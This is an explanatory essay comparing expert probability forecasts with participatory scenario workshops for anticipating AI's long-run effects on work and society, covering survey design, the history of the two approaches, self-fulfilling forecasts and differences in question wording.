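# Expert forecasts and participatory scenarios as ways of anticipating the long-run effects of AI

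## What expert forecasts and participatory scenarios are

Expert forecasting and participatory scenario-building are two ways of anticipating how artificial intelligence (AI) will affect society. In a forecasting exercise, the organiser asks specialists for probabilities, dates or quantities and usually combines their answers into one. In a participatory scenario exercise, people who will live with the technology, or who will have to act on it, describe futures that could happen or that they would want to happen. Most scenario work assumes that present choices will partly determine the future. Research institutes, public agencies and labour organisations now apply both methods to AI, and the results can look hard to compare even when the subject is the same.

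Suppose we want to know how AI will change paid work by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, run from October 2025 to February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 generalist forecasters with strong records and 401 members of the public. One item was the US labour force participation rate, roughly the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6% in 2025. The economists gave a 14% chance that AI would advance rapidly enough by 2030 to run a business as well as a competent chief executive. In that event, they expected participation to fall to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050, with an 80% chance that the 2050 figure would lie between 45.5% and 61%. The institute did not ask about 2040, but a straight line between the 2030 and 2050 forecasts gives about 57%.

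The Vienna Chamber of Labour, the statutory body that represents employees, has published four scenarios for the year 2040, without percentages for how likely each one is. According to news.at's *Dystopie oder Fortschritt*, researchers developed them over two years with works councillors, trade unionists and practitioners. In the scenario the Chamber treats as its goal, geopolitical tension has eased and employees share in decisions about AI. In another, people come to trust well-regulated AI systems so much that they give up their say at work. The other two are dystopias in which companies and authoritarian governments decide how to use AI, and digital surveillance shapes the working day. The Chamber describes the set as a test environment for checking which present steps would still make sense if things turn out worse than hoped. It also names six levers for action, including a union voice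 from the moment an employer introduces AI.

### Likely, plausible and wanted

An expert-elicited forecast is a probability, date or quantity that an organiser collects from specialists by a set procedure and usually combines. A scenario describes how a future could come about, and its makers present it as plausible or desirable, not as the most likely outcome. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) adds that the situation in a scenario should trace back to current events, trends and policies. Scenario-building is participatory when the makers include people who will be affected or must act, not only specialists.

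These definitions rely on three notions that people easily confuse. The first is probability, a number between 0 and 1. The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every case must add up to 1, and a story can never be more probable than its least probable part. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.3 to US labor force participation falling below 58% by 2040 (the numbers here are invented). If it does, she gives 0.5 to office software, rather than robots, being the main cause. If both of those hold, she gives 0.4 to unions winning a shorter working week in response. The whole story then has a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.06.

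An account is plausible if a reader can follow each step from the present and finds no contradiction. Several incompatible accounts can all be plausible, and there is no limit on their combined plausibility as there is on their combined probability. Detail often makes an account easier to believe, but adding it can only lower the account's probability or leave it unchanged. A plausible account is therefore not necessarily a likely one. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, state that scenario-writers aim for plausibility instead of trying to predict events, which they regard as impossible.

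What people want can also differ from what they expect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, nearly 72% of the economists supported a retraining programme for workers in jobs at high risk of automation, but the economists gave it a 10% chance of being adopted.

### Three questions about the future

The standard classification of scenarios, set out in *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006), is based on what the user wants to know. Predictive studies address what will happen, explorative studies what can happen, and normative studies how a specific target can be reached. Each type has two sub-types, which FoAM's *scenario methods* lists, and the work example shows how much they differ.

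- **Predictive.** A *forecast* states what will happen if the likeliest development unfolds. A *what-if* study states what will happen given some specified event. The economists' figures for a world of rapid AI progress belong here, and forecasters would call them conditional forecasts.
- **Explorative.** *External* scenarios vary the things that the user cannot control. For a trade union these might be the pace of AI research and relations between the great powers. *Strategic* scenarios vary the user's own moves, so the union might trace what follows if it bargains over AI early or late.
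- **Normative.** *Preserving* scenarios show how to reach a goal within present structures, for example full employment under existing labour law. *Transforming* scenarios start from the judgement that present structures stand in the way, and so they include changing those structures.

Börjeson and colleagues concede that early scenario developers such as Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener would have rejected the first entry, because they would not have called a prediction a scenario. The paper includes it because many practitioners use the word that way. The stricter usage is clearer for AI, where a reader needs to know whether an account of 2040 is somebody's best guess. In that usage, a forecast describes what will happen, and a scenario describes what can happen or how to reach a goal. The Forecasting Research Institute's "rapid scenario" shows how loose terms can confuse readers, because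 it describes the world in 2030 and respondents attached a probability to it, which scenario-makers usually decline to do.

There is also a dispute about whether "normative" refers to one property or two. Backcasting, the method most closely tied to normative work, starts from a desired future and works back to the steps that would lead to it. However, the scenario typology of van Notten (2003) lists the inclusion of norms and the vantage point (forward from today or backward from a future date) as separate characteristics. Recent practice supports the separation, since people have reasoned backward without first choosing a future to aim for. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* describes a two-day meeting in Washington where 46 people from AI laboratories, organised labour, civil society and international organisations took two very different AI futures and worked backward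 to actions worth taking in 2026 whichever one arrived.

The types classify questions, so a single project that needs to ask more than one kind can also move from one type to another. The European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights describes doing this in *Exploring futures of fundamental rights in the European Union*. It first built five explorative scenarios for 2040, then developed a set of desirable visions with pathways towards them.

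### Who answers, and in what form

An organiser has to decide whether to ask experts or citizens, and separately whether to ask them for numbers or stories. All four combinations exist in current work on AI, though people often describe the choice of method as one between experts with numbers and citizens with stories.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel collects forecasts of probabilities and quantities from a standing panel of 339 experts. Its median member expects AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030 (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Metaculus is much more open, since anyone with an account can enter a forecast. Its *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives a combined forecast that US employment will fall by about 3% by 2035, while the official projection is that it will grow by about 3%. Forecasters on the platform disagree widely, and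 one of its professional forecasters expects a fall of roughly 11% once workers who have given up looking for a job are counted.

Specialists write scenarios too. The narrative *AI 2027* is the best-known example, but CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* explains its method in more detail. Its researchers chose nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI can speed up AI research threefold, and considered all 512 combinations. They discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten. They say they left out futures in which powerful, freely downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, not because its absence is unlikely. Job loss is not among the nine conditions because the researchers treated it as a consequence of how autonomous AI becomes, so a reader interested in work in 2040 would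 have to infer it from those conditions.

The remaining combination is the citizens' workshop. SCRIPTS's *No miracles, no aliens! How will AI transform liberal societies by 2036?* (2026) describes one in Berlin, where 17 people of different ages and professions developed a dystopia, a utopia and an ambivalent future in an afternoon.

| | Probabilities, dates or quantities | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
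| **Specialists** | Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Tetlock and Karger) | *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (CFG) |
| **A wider group** | Labor Automation Forecasting Hub (Metaculus) | Berlin workshop on 2036 (SCRIPTS) |

The cells overlap. Metaculus includes both an open community and professional forecasters. The EU rights agency calls its process participatory, yet the 35 people in its scenario workshop were all experts, from EU institutions, national human rights bodies, universities and civil society. They may well have represented affected groups competently, but readers still need to check who took part when a process is called participatory. A wider group can also take part without a workshop. In the study by Kieslich and colleagues, 119 news consumers, content creators and technology developers each wrote a short story about generative AI and the news in an online survey.

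The Forecasting Research Institute asked economists and the general public the same questions, which allows a rough comparison of their answers. On average, economists put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, as opposed to slow progress, at 61%, AI experts at 62%, top generalist forecasters at 55% and the public at 59%. Policy preferences differed much more, with 57.1% of the public and 13.7% of the economists in favour of adopting a job guarantee. This one survey suggests that the case for asking non-specialists is strongest where the question concerns what people want, though close averages can hide large differences within each group and do not show that any group is right. Kieslich and colleagues make a broader case for participation, arguing that expert foresight is prone to bias and that laypeople notice side effects in everyday life that specialists miss. A survey with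 fixed questions cannot test that argument, because it concerns which outcomes are considered in the first place.

### Where the two lines come from

Both approaches trace back to the RAND Corporation, the Californian research organisation that advised the US Air Force in the early Cold War. Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and others developed the Delphi method there in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, the organiser sends back a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and the experts revise their own answers over several rounds. This is meant to let experts consider each other's reasons without letting the most senior or loudest people decide the outcome.

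Forecasting tournaments introduced a systematic check of forecasts against events, which Delphi panels had rarely faced. From 2011, IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran a contest in which thousands of people gave probabilities for geopolitical questions. Most questions resolved within months, and the organisers scored every answer. The term "superforecaster" comes from this contest. The Forecasting Research Institute applies it to people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in one of the contest's years, or who did very well on a successor platform.

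Kahn was a nuclear strategist at RAND in the same decade, and SCRIPTS credits him with developing modern scenario planning to think through wars that others called unthinkable. Around 1970, planners at the oil company Shell adopted the technique to make managers consider an oil supply disruption that few of them expected. Shell still publishes scenarios, and CFG's researchers list the 2025 set among their models.

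Small professional teams wrote these early scenarios to advise people in power. Participatory scenarios have different origins. In France in the 1960s, Bertrand de Jouvenel promoted the word "futuribles", a blend of *futur* and *possible*, for the many futures that could still follow from the present and from which a society might choose. The writer Robert Jungk gave a similar idea a democratic form in his "future workshops", where ordinary citizens criticised present conditions, imagined alternatives freely, and then worked out how to realise some part of them. The format is still in use. ZeMKI's *Society 2035* (2026) announces a future workshop on the digital public sphere for October 2026 in a Bremen community centre. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a workshop that drew on the same tradition, in which participants set out desirable futures ten years ahead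 and then turned them into plans for action. The organisers chose not to seek consensus because they thought it tends to silence minority views.

Participatory technology assessment is a closely related method. From the 1980s, public bodies in Denmark and elsewhere convened lay panels to question experts about a new technology and deliver a judgement. Richard Sclove, quoted by Barnett and colleagues, defines its purpose as letting people with little representation form and express informed judgements on complex topics. Computer scientists took up these methods late. Barnett and colleagues found an average of two relevant scenario papers a year in the main computing library between 2015 and 2020, and 15 in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59 papers they reviewed.

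### What a long horizon does to each

Forecasting tournaments worked because forecasters got feedback, which a long horizon delays by years. Someone who is wrong about an election three months away finds out in three months, but a forecast made in 2026 about work in 2040 cannot be scored for fourteen years. By then, governments will have made most of the decisions it might have informed. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to compare its groups for accuracy as results come in, but its 2050 questions will close two decades after its 2030 questions. Accurate forecasts for 2030 would be encouraging, but would not show that the same people can forecast twenty years further ahead.

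Scenario-makers do not face this difficulty in the same form, because they do not claim to predict what will happen. Their difficulty is that some of the people their scenarios concern are too young to take part or not yet born. Someone who takes a first job at 18 in 2040 was about four years old in 2026. *The Future of Work in Europe* (Barthel and Wlusek, 2025) reports on workshops in eight EU countries whose organisers took care to include young people among the 215 participants. But one of the two horizons was fifty years, and hardly anyone who will be under 50 in 2075 had been born when the workshops met. Participants had to imagine those people's interests, with the help of five invented personas representing different parts of the workforce. Some of today's adults may also go on to work in occupations that AI creates in the 2030s, which do not yet have a union or works council that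 an organiser could invite.

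## Deciding whether a question about AI's effects can be forecast

Before choosing between a survey of experts and a workshop, an organiser has to work out what kind of question people are asking. The most useful test is whose decisions the answer depends on. Probabilities are useful when the askers cannot influence the outcome or when it depends on what other people choose. They are less useful when it depends on what the askers themselves choose, because the askers are still deciding what to do.

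### Sorting the question

The group a question belongs to can depend on who is asking. If a software company in California asks whether EU law will require employers to consult staff before introducing AI, it is asking about other people's choices, whereas a member of the European Parliament would be asking partly about her own. The organiser can sort a question in five steps.

1. Write down who is asking, and reword the question until people who disagree now would accept the same answer later. "Will AI harm workers?" fails this test, while "Will US labour force participation be below 58% in 2040?" passes.
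2. List the developments and decisions that could change the answer, with the person or body responsible for each decision.
3. Estimate how far the answer would move if the askers did as much as they realistically could, compared with doing nothing. If it would hardly move, ask for an ordinary forecast.
4. If it would move a lot, ask what would follow from each action open to the askers, and leave out the question of which action they will take.
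5. Find out whether the people who make the other decisions are likely to read the forecast and act differently because of it.

The Vienna Chamber of Labour, which wrote the four scenarios for 2040, could apply these steps to clerical jobs in the city. The Chamber has almost no influence on the pace of AI research in the United States and China. It can sometimes persuade employers, who decide whether to replace staff with AI, and it controls how hard it bargains. Suppose experts think there is a 0.55 chance that a fifth of the city's clerical jobs will disappear by 2040 if the Chamber ignores AI, and a 0.50 chance if it makes AI its main bargaining issue (these numbers are invented). A single forecast of about a half is then good enough for planning. If the two figures were 0.7 and 0.3, the same forecast would hide how much the Chamber could reduce the risk by bargaining over AI.

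The result also depends on how many groups the organiser includes among those asking the question. One works council can do little about national law, but a meeting of unions, employers and ministries may control most of the decisions on the list, in which case the question is mainly about what the participants themselves will choose.

### Do choices rule out probabilities?

Many people who build scenarios would object to asking for probabilities wherever human choices are involved. Pérez-Ortiz (2024), in *From Prediction to Foresight*, writes that predictions present a fixed future and so leave little room for hope or new initiatives. As an argument, the objection has three premises and a conclusion:

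- AI's effects on society depend on choices that people have not yet made.
- Until people make those choices, nothing settles which way they will go.
- If nothing yet settles an outcome, nobody can justify a probability for it.
- Therefore nobody can justify a probability for AI's effects on society.

The first premise is broadly true, although some effects depend on choices much more than others. The second is harder to assess, because it could mean that choices are undetermined or only that we do not know them yet. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) lists free will among the recognised obstacles to predicting social events, along with the complexity of society and the tendency of predictions to alter what they predict. The third premise fails even if choices are undetermined. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines when a particular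 atom of radium-226 will decay, yet physicists know that it has a 50% chance of decaying within about 1,600 years.

A probability can also express how strongly the evidence supports an outcome, and there is often good evidence about how people choose. For example, employers respond to wages, and governments to elections. Most of the questions in the US intelligence agency's forecasting contest were about what governments, voters or armed groups would do, and some people forecast these much better than others (how far that skill extends to long horizons is a separate question). When economists gave a retraining programme a 10% chance of adoption, they were forecasting a political choice, and their estimate was meaningful even though legislators were free to adopt the programme.

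The objection is partly right. No government has yet had to decide how to tax an economy in which AI systems do most of the work, so past behaviour is a poor guide to what governments would do. This is a reason to give a wide range of probabilities, or to say that the evidence barely supports any range. Pérez-Ortiz's complaint is also more convincing as a claim about readers. A forecast that most clerical jobs will disappear may persuade people that resistance is pointless, even if the forecast is reasonable. That would be a reason to publish it differently, perhaps with a second estimate that assumes a particular law passes.

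### Predicting one's own choice

The argument is stronger when the forecaster and the chooser are the same person. Suppose a minister is deciding whether to make employers consult their staff about AI, and an official asks her how likely she is to do it. The philosophers Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi held that she cannot coherently answer while she is still deciding, which Levi described as deliberation crowding out prediction.

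One argument for the thesis relies on bets. Philosophers often measure a person's probability for an event by the odds at which she would bet on it. But if the minister holds a bet that pays €1,000 when she imposes the duty, she can collect the money by imposing it. The price she would pay for the bet then depends on whether she would prefer to impose the duty given the extra €1,000, so it does not measure what she expected beforehand. Levi also pointed out that someone who is certain she will not do something no longer treats it as an option.

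Critics such as James Joyce and Alan Hájek think people can have probabilities for their own acts. A bet may be a bad way to measure such a probability because it can change it, just as a hot thermometer warms a small cup of water, but the water still has a temperature. The minister may have given in to the employers' federation three times before, and it would be odd if she had to ignore this evidence because it is about her. Levi's point about certainty rules out only probabilities of 0 and 1, so she could still say 0.3. Defenders of the thesis can reply that a minister who treats her own weakness as a fixed fact has stopped deciding whether to resist.

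The critics seem to be right that there can be a probability that the minister will give in, but it is not much use to her, because being likely to give in is not a reason to do it. She needs to know what would happen to workers and firms if she imposed the duty and if she did not, and experts can forecast both.

The thesis also applies to far fewer people than the slogan "we make our own future" suggests, because a society consists of many people who each make their own decisions. A member of the European Parliament can decide her own vote and still estimate how the other 719 members will vote. Similarly, almost anyone an organiser asks about AI and work will mostly be predicting what other people do.

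### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate researchers had a version of this argument in 2001. The year before, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, had published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, which differed in population, economic growth and technology. The panel called them equally sound and declined to say how likely each one was. When it combined the scenarios with climate models, it projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C by 2100.

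The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001) that to combat global warming we must first assess how likely it is. A government that sees only a range of possible warming cannot tell whether the upper end, 5.8 °C, is unlikely or as likely as not. If experts do not provide probabilities, readers will probably invent their own, and the easiest way is to count every scenario equally. Suppose a team writes four scenarios for 2040 and employment falls in three of them. Equal weights give a 75% chance of falling employment. Adding a fifth scenario in which employment holds up lowers that chance to 60%, even though nobody has learned anything new about employment.

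Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, refused to assign probabilities to them. They argued that scientists obtain probabilities from repeated observations, and the twenty-first century will happen only once. The parts of a social scenario also depend on each other, so an analyst cannot draw a birth rate and a rate of economic growth separately. Finally, they feared that experts' guesses would make the uncertainty look smaller than it was.

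The first of these reasons is too broad, since it would also rule out probabilities for elections and wars. The second is only a reason to calculate carefully, because a forecaster can give the growth rate a different probability for each birth rate. The fear of false precision is more serious, but giving a wide range of probabilities would convey uncertainty better than giving none.

A better reason for refusing to assign probabilities is that the governments reading the scenarios would also decide much of what happened to emissions. But the 40 scenarios deliberately left out new climate policies, so experts could have estimated how likely each level of emissions was without them. Governments could then have compared those estimates with what a policy would achieve. Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005) later did something similar in *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and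 emissions pathways*, which assessed how likely dangerous warming was under different pathways.

Some decisions can be made without assigning probabilities to the scenarios. The IPCC (2007) describes a study in which O'Neill and Oppenheimer examined three levels at which the concentration of carbon dioxide might stabilise: 450, 550 and 650 parts per million. They concluded that none would prevent widespread bleaching of coral reefs in 2100. Someone worried about reefs could act on that result without knowing which level was most likely. Similarly, if a training fund for clerical workers paid for itself in every scenario of AI adoption, the decision to set it up would not depend on which scenario was most likely.

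### Four conceptions of the future

Schneider and his opponents disagreed about probability, and also about what thinking about the future is for. In *Four approaches to anticipatory climate governance*, Muiderman, Gupta and colleagues reviewed 144 articles, mostly on climate and sustainability, and found four underlying conceptions of the future, each implying different action in the present.

| Conception | What people can know | What to do now | Purpose |
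|---|---|---|---|
| **Probable futures** | Past patterns help experts judge how likely different futures are | Plan strategically and put the most important risks first | Reduce future risks |
| **Plausible futures** | Several futures could happen, and nobody can rank them by likelihood | Build the capacity to cope with any of them, and involve the public | Find a way through uncertainty |
| **Pluralistic futures** | Different groups imagine different worlds, and what seems plausible depends on who is judging | Bring people together to imagine alternatives and start on them | Create a transformed future |
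| **Performative futures** | Nobody can know the future, and any claim about it has political effects today | Examine which options and interests the claim favours | Expose the politics of the claim |

Suppose a labour ministry hears a forecast that a fifth of clerical jobs will disappear by 2035 (again an invented figure). An official concerned with probable futures would ask how confident the experts are and set aside money for unemployment benefits accordingly. A colleague concerned with plausible futures would check whether the benefits office could cope if the true share were a twentieth or a half. On the pluralistic view, the ministry should ask clerical workers what they want their work to become. Someone who treats futures as performative would ask who paid for the forecast and whether employers are using it to make redundancies look inevitable.

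All four responses are sensible, and the ministry could do all of them. Muiderman and colleagues present the conceptions as ideal types without strict boundaries. *The anticipatory governance of sustainability transformations* reports that most people in a global network of food-systems foresight practitioners combine fundamentally different assumptions about the future. Mixing conceptions causes trouble mainly when an organiser applies two of them to the same statement without saying so, for example by presenting what participants want as though it were also what experts expect.

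The performative conception includes the factual claim that statements about the future change what people do. Economists worked on a precise version of this claim long before anyone applied it to AI.

### When publishing a forecast changes the outcome

Reflexivity is the effect of a published forecast or scenario on the thing it describes. If a traffic service reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to that road and fill it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change economic behaviour and so invalidate itself.

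In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani and, separately, Herbert Simon asked whether a forecaster could allow for people's reactions to a forecast and publish a figure that would still come true. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered price forecasts. Simon considered election forecasts, which may attract voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog.

Let p be the published probability of an event, and let R(p) be its true probability once people have reacted to the forecast. The forecast is self-consistent if R(p) = p. At least one self-consistent forecast exists if R is continuous, which means that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the true probability jump. The true probability cannot be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so as p rises from 0 to 1, the difference between the true probability and the forecast must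 equal zero at some point.

For example, suppose an institute publishes a forecast p of the probability that criminals will use AI to shut down a country's payment system. The forecast leads banks to take precautions, so the true probability becomes 0.6 − 0.4p (the numbers here and in the next example are invented). The self-consistent forecast solves p = 0.6 − 0.4p, so p = 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43. If the institute instead publishes 0.6, its estimate for a world without the warning, the risk falls to 0.36 and the institute looks alarmist. If it then publishes 0.36, banks relax and the risk rises to 0.46. Further updates give 0.42 and 0.43. The updates converge because changing the forecast changes the true probability by a smaller amount.

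An accurate forecast is no longer guaranteed to exist if people react suddenly to what is published. Suppose the risk is 0.7, and the government will impose strict security rules that cut it to 0.2 only if the forecast is 0.5 or higher. No published forecast can then be right, because any forecast below 0.5 leaves the risk at 0.7 and any other lowers it to 0.2. The most accurate forecast is just under 0.5, which is wrong by about 0.2 and leaves the country unprotected. A forecast of 0.7 is wrong by 0.5, but it leads the government to impose the rules.

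Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that a forecaster can deal with such jumps by choosing at random between forecasts. In the cyberattack example, an institute that advised many similar countries could publish 0.499 in six cases out of ten and 0.5 in the other four. Attacks would then happen in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.5 of the countries. Rounded to whole percentages, the institute's forecasts would all be 50% and therefore well calibrated, but each country's forecast would still be wrong by 0.2 or 0.3. Perdomo proves that forecasts in such settings can be perfectly calibrated yet explain none of the variation in outcomes. The method doesn't help with a single question about one country.

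A steeper response can create the opposite problem, in which several forecasts are right. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability p of a run on a bank. Depositors read it, and the true probability becomes p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9). The graph of this function is S-shaped because the forecast has most influence near the middle. Forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 each match the probability that results. Depositors would much prefer 0.1, but checking the forecast against events gives the newspaper no reason to choose it.

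Rewarding accuracy can even make things worse. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), so a lower score is better. The expected score is 0.09 for a forecast of either 0.1 or 0.9. But if the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the true probability becomes 0.946 and the expected score falls to 0.054, the best available. A forecaster who cared only about her score would therefore make that announcement and probably cause a run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that when forecasts affect outcomes, scoring rules that normally reward honesty usually reward a forecast that is not self-consistent. They also find that prediction markets, where many people trade on an outcome, produce forecasts that are self-consistent or close to it.

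Even then, someone has to choose between self-consistent forecasts that lead to different outcomes. That is a decision about what should happen, and the people responsible for the outcome should make it openly.

Self-consistent forecasts are also hard to find in practice. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster has to know everything about how people will respond, including how far they will believe her, and the right figure changes with their degree of belief. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. An organiser can at least ask experts for two probabilities, one assuming that nobody publishes the forecast and the other assuming that ministers and companies read it. If the two are close, reflexivity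 is probably a minor concern for that question.

### Moore's law and the evidence on AI

Whether forecasts of AI have changed AI is a separate question from whether they could. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie distinguished three degrees of influence, which *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises. In the weakest, people simply use a model or forecast. In the second, using it changes what they do. In the strongest, their changed behaviour makes the world more like the model. People often cite evidence for the weakest in support of the strongest.

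Moore's law is the best comparison case. In 1965 Gordon Moore noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling about every year, and he expected this to continue for a decade. In 1975 he revised the forecast to a doubling every two years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how the observation became a shared target. The US semiconductor industry based its technology roadmaps on it, which helped companies, investors and governments coordinate their plans. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew that it would fall behind if it didn't keep pace.

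The roadmaps, a participant's testimony and a clear mechanism are good evidence that companies changed their plans because of the forecast. It is harder to say how much faster chips improved as a result. Chipmakers would have competed to make components smaller even without the forecast, and they could not have kept up with the predicted pace if the physics had not allowed it.

The evidence about AI is much thinner. Sarma and colleagues state that optimistic forecasts bring funding and talent into AI and may speed up its development, while pessimistic ones may reduce investment. They support this with Moore's law and give no documented case from AI. (Language models wrote most of the first draft of their RAND report, and researchers then checked and revised it.) They also say that decision-makers have tended to underuse forecasts, partly because a bare probability does not show what their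 decisions would change. Both statements could be true if investors respond to forecasts more than governments do, but that would need evidence.

Public officials have read these forecasts and adopted the language of a race between companies or countries to build advanced AI first. US Vice President JD Vance said in a 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progress accelerates sharply within a few years. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first, and the White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race". But Washington also had commercial and military reasons to support its AI companies, and it might have followed the same policy without any forecast. The claim that predictions of early, powerful AI caused the present level of investment is still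 a conjecture.

There are theoretical reasons to take the conjecture seriously. Palacio-Vera divides people into "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits. When everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible. Two governments would be trackers if each would speed up only when it expected the other to do so. A mistaken report that one was racing could then start a race. Nobody has established that governments or AI companies behave like this. Some might respond to news of a rival's lead by giving up, or by proposing an agreement.

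Research on voters suggests caution about even the direction of the effect. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note that polls may move voters towards the leading party or the one behind, and that published studies disagree about the strength of both effects. In an experiment with a diverse national sample, people changed their attitudes to a policy when they learned how many others supported it, but not when they learned how likely it was to pass. A probability may therefore influence readers less than a report of what other people want. To collect direct evidence on AI forecasts, organisers could ask the ministries and companies they hope to reach to write down their plans before a forecast appears, then check which plans change. They would learn more if they gave the forecast to some of these organisations several months before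 the others.

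## Eliciting and combining expert forecasts

An organiser who wants probabilities from experts has to choose a panel, write questions whose answers can be checked later, supply base rates, ask for numbers and reasons, let people revise, combine the answers and publish how much the answers differ. Each step can go wrong, but an organiser who has kept the right records can usually see the errors in the data. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is the best case to study because its staff have published their recruitment figures, question wording and some of their mistakes. They have sent the panel five or six questions roughly every month since June 2025.

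### Choosing the panel

Most earlier surveys of AI experts invited people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. These researchers know how AI systems work, but many know no more about labour markets or legislation than other educated people do. LEAP recruited more widely. Its 339 experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 employees of AI companies, 68 economists and 119 policy researchers. It puts the same questions to 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public, so readers can see whether expertise affects the answers. Tetlock and Karger found only small differences between the four kinds of expert, and superforecasters expected slightly less progress than the experts did. The public differed more from the experts, with a median forecast that generative AI would assist in 10% of US work hours by 2030, compared with the experts' 18%.

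People who accept an invitation often differ from those who ignore it. Organisers can check for this by comparing the two groups on characteristics they know for everyone invited. At LEAP, 28% of the experts who replied had ties to Effective Altruism, a movement whose funders support much of the research on AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 18% of the invitation list but only 8% of respondents. Tetlock and Karger gave more weight to underrepresented groups and less to overrepresented ones, and the overall forecasts hardly changed. This suggests that imbalances in those characteristics had little effect on the forecasts. Reweighting would not correct the results if laboratory employees who had time for a monthly survey think differently from colleagues who did not.

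A standing panel also loses members. The number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% between the first wave and the second, then by 4%. If mostly sceptics leave, the average forecast will rise even if nobody changes their mind. An organiser should therefore measure changes only among people who answered both waves.

One way to check forecasters' effort is to measure how long they spend. LEAP pays experts $2,000 a year to complete twelve surveys, with extra prizes for accuracy. In the first three waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, or seven to nine minutes a question. The median superforecaster was paid half as much and spent 90 minutes on each survey.

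### Questions that events can settle

A forecasting question needs a date, a source for the answer and a rule for awkward cases. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. With a vaguer question, forecasters on both sides could have claimed to be right. The drawback of this precision is that a reader of the 50% forecast may want to know whether governments will restrict AI at all, which is a different and more likely event.

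Respondents can also misread a precise question. LEAP's staff dropped one about the use of AI in school lessons because too many people misunderstood it. For a more prominent question, respondents read descriptions of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" AI progress, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for actual progress. The average expert predicted 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow". The institute first reported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress, but corrected the text after the blogger titotal explained why a predicted share of votes is not a probability.

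Suppose a panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens, and 20% to choose it even if it does not (the numbers are invented). Her best prediction of the share who choose "rapid" is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. If another panellist had the same expectations of her colleagues but predicted a share of 23%, she would have to believe there was only about a 4% chance of rapid progress.

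At least one superforecaster admitted answering as though the question asked for a probability, and nobody knows how many others did the same. Another critic objected that even the "slow" description included household robots that could load a dishwasher, which left no option for people who expected less. The 23% and 28% are therefore weak evidence of what the experts believe about AI in 2030. The institute asked for shares because it could check them against a later vote, and titotal proposed asking for the probability as well.

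### What wording did to the AI Impacts surveys

Two equally clear questions can seem to mean the same thing and still get very different answers. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed published machine-learning researchers. It asks some of them when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It asks others about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation. The answers differ widely, although the dates should be close because an occupation is a collection of tasks.

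| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| **2022** | 2059 | 2164 |
| **2023** | 2047 | 2116 |
| **December 2024** | 2042 | 2098 |

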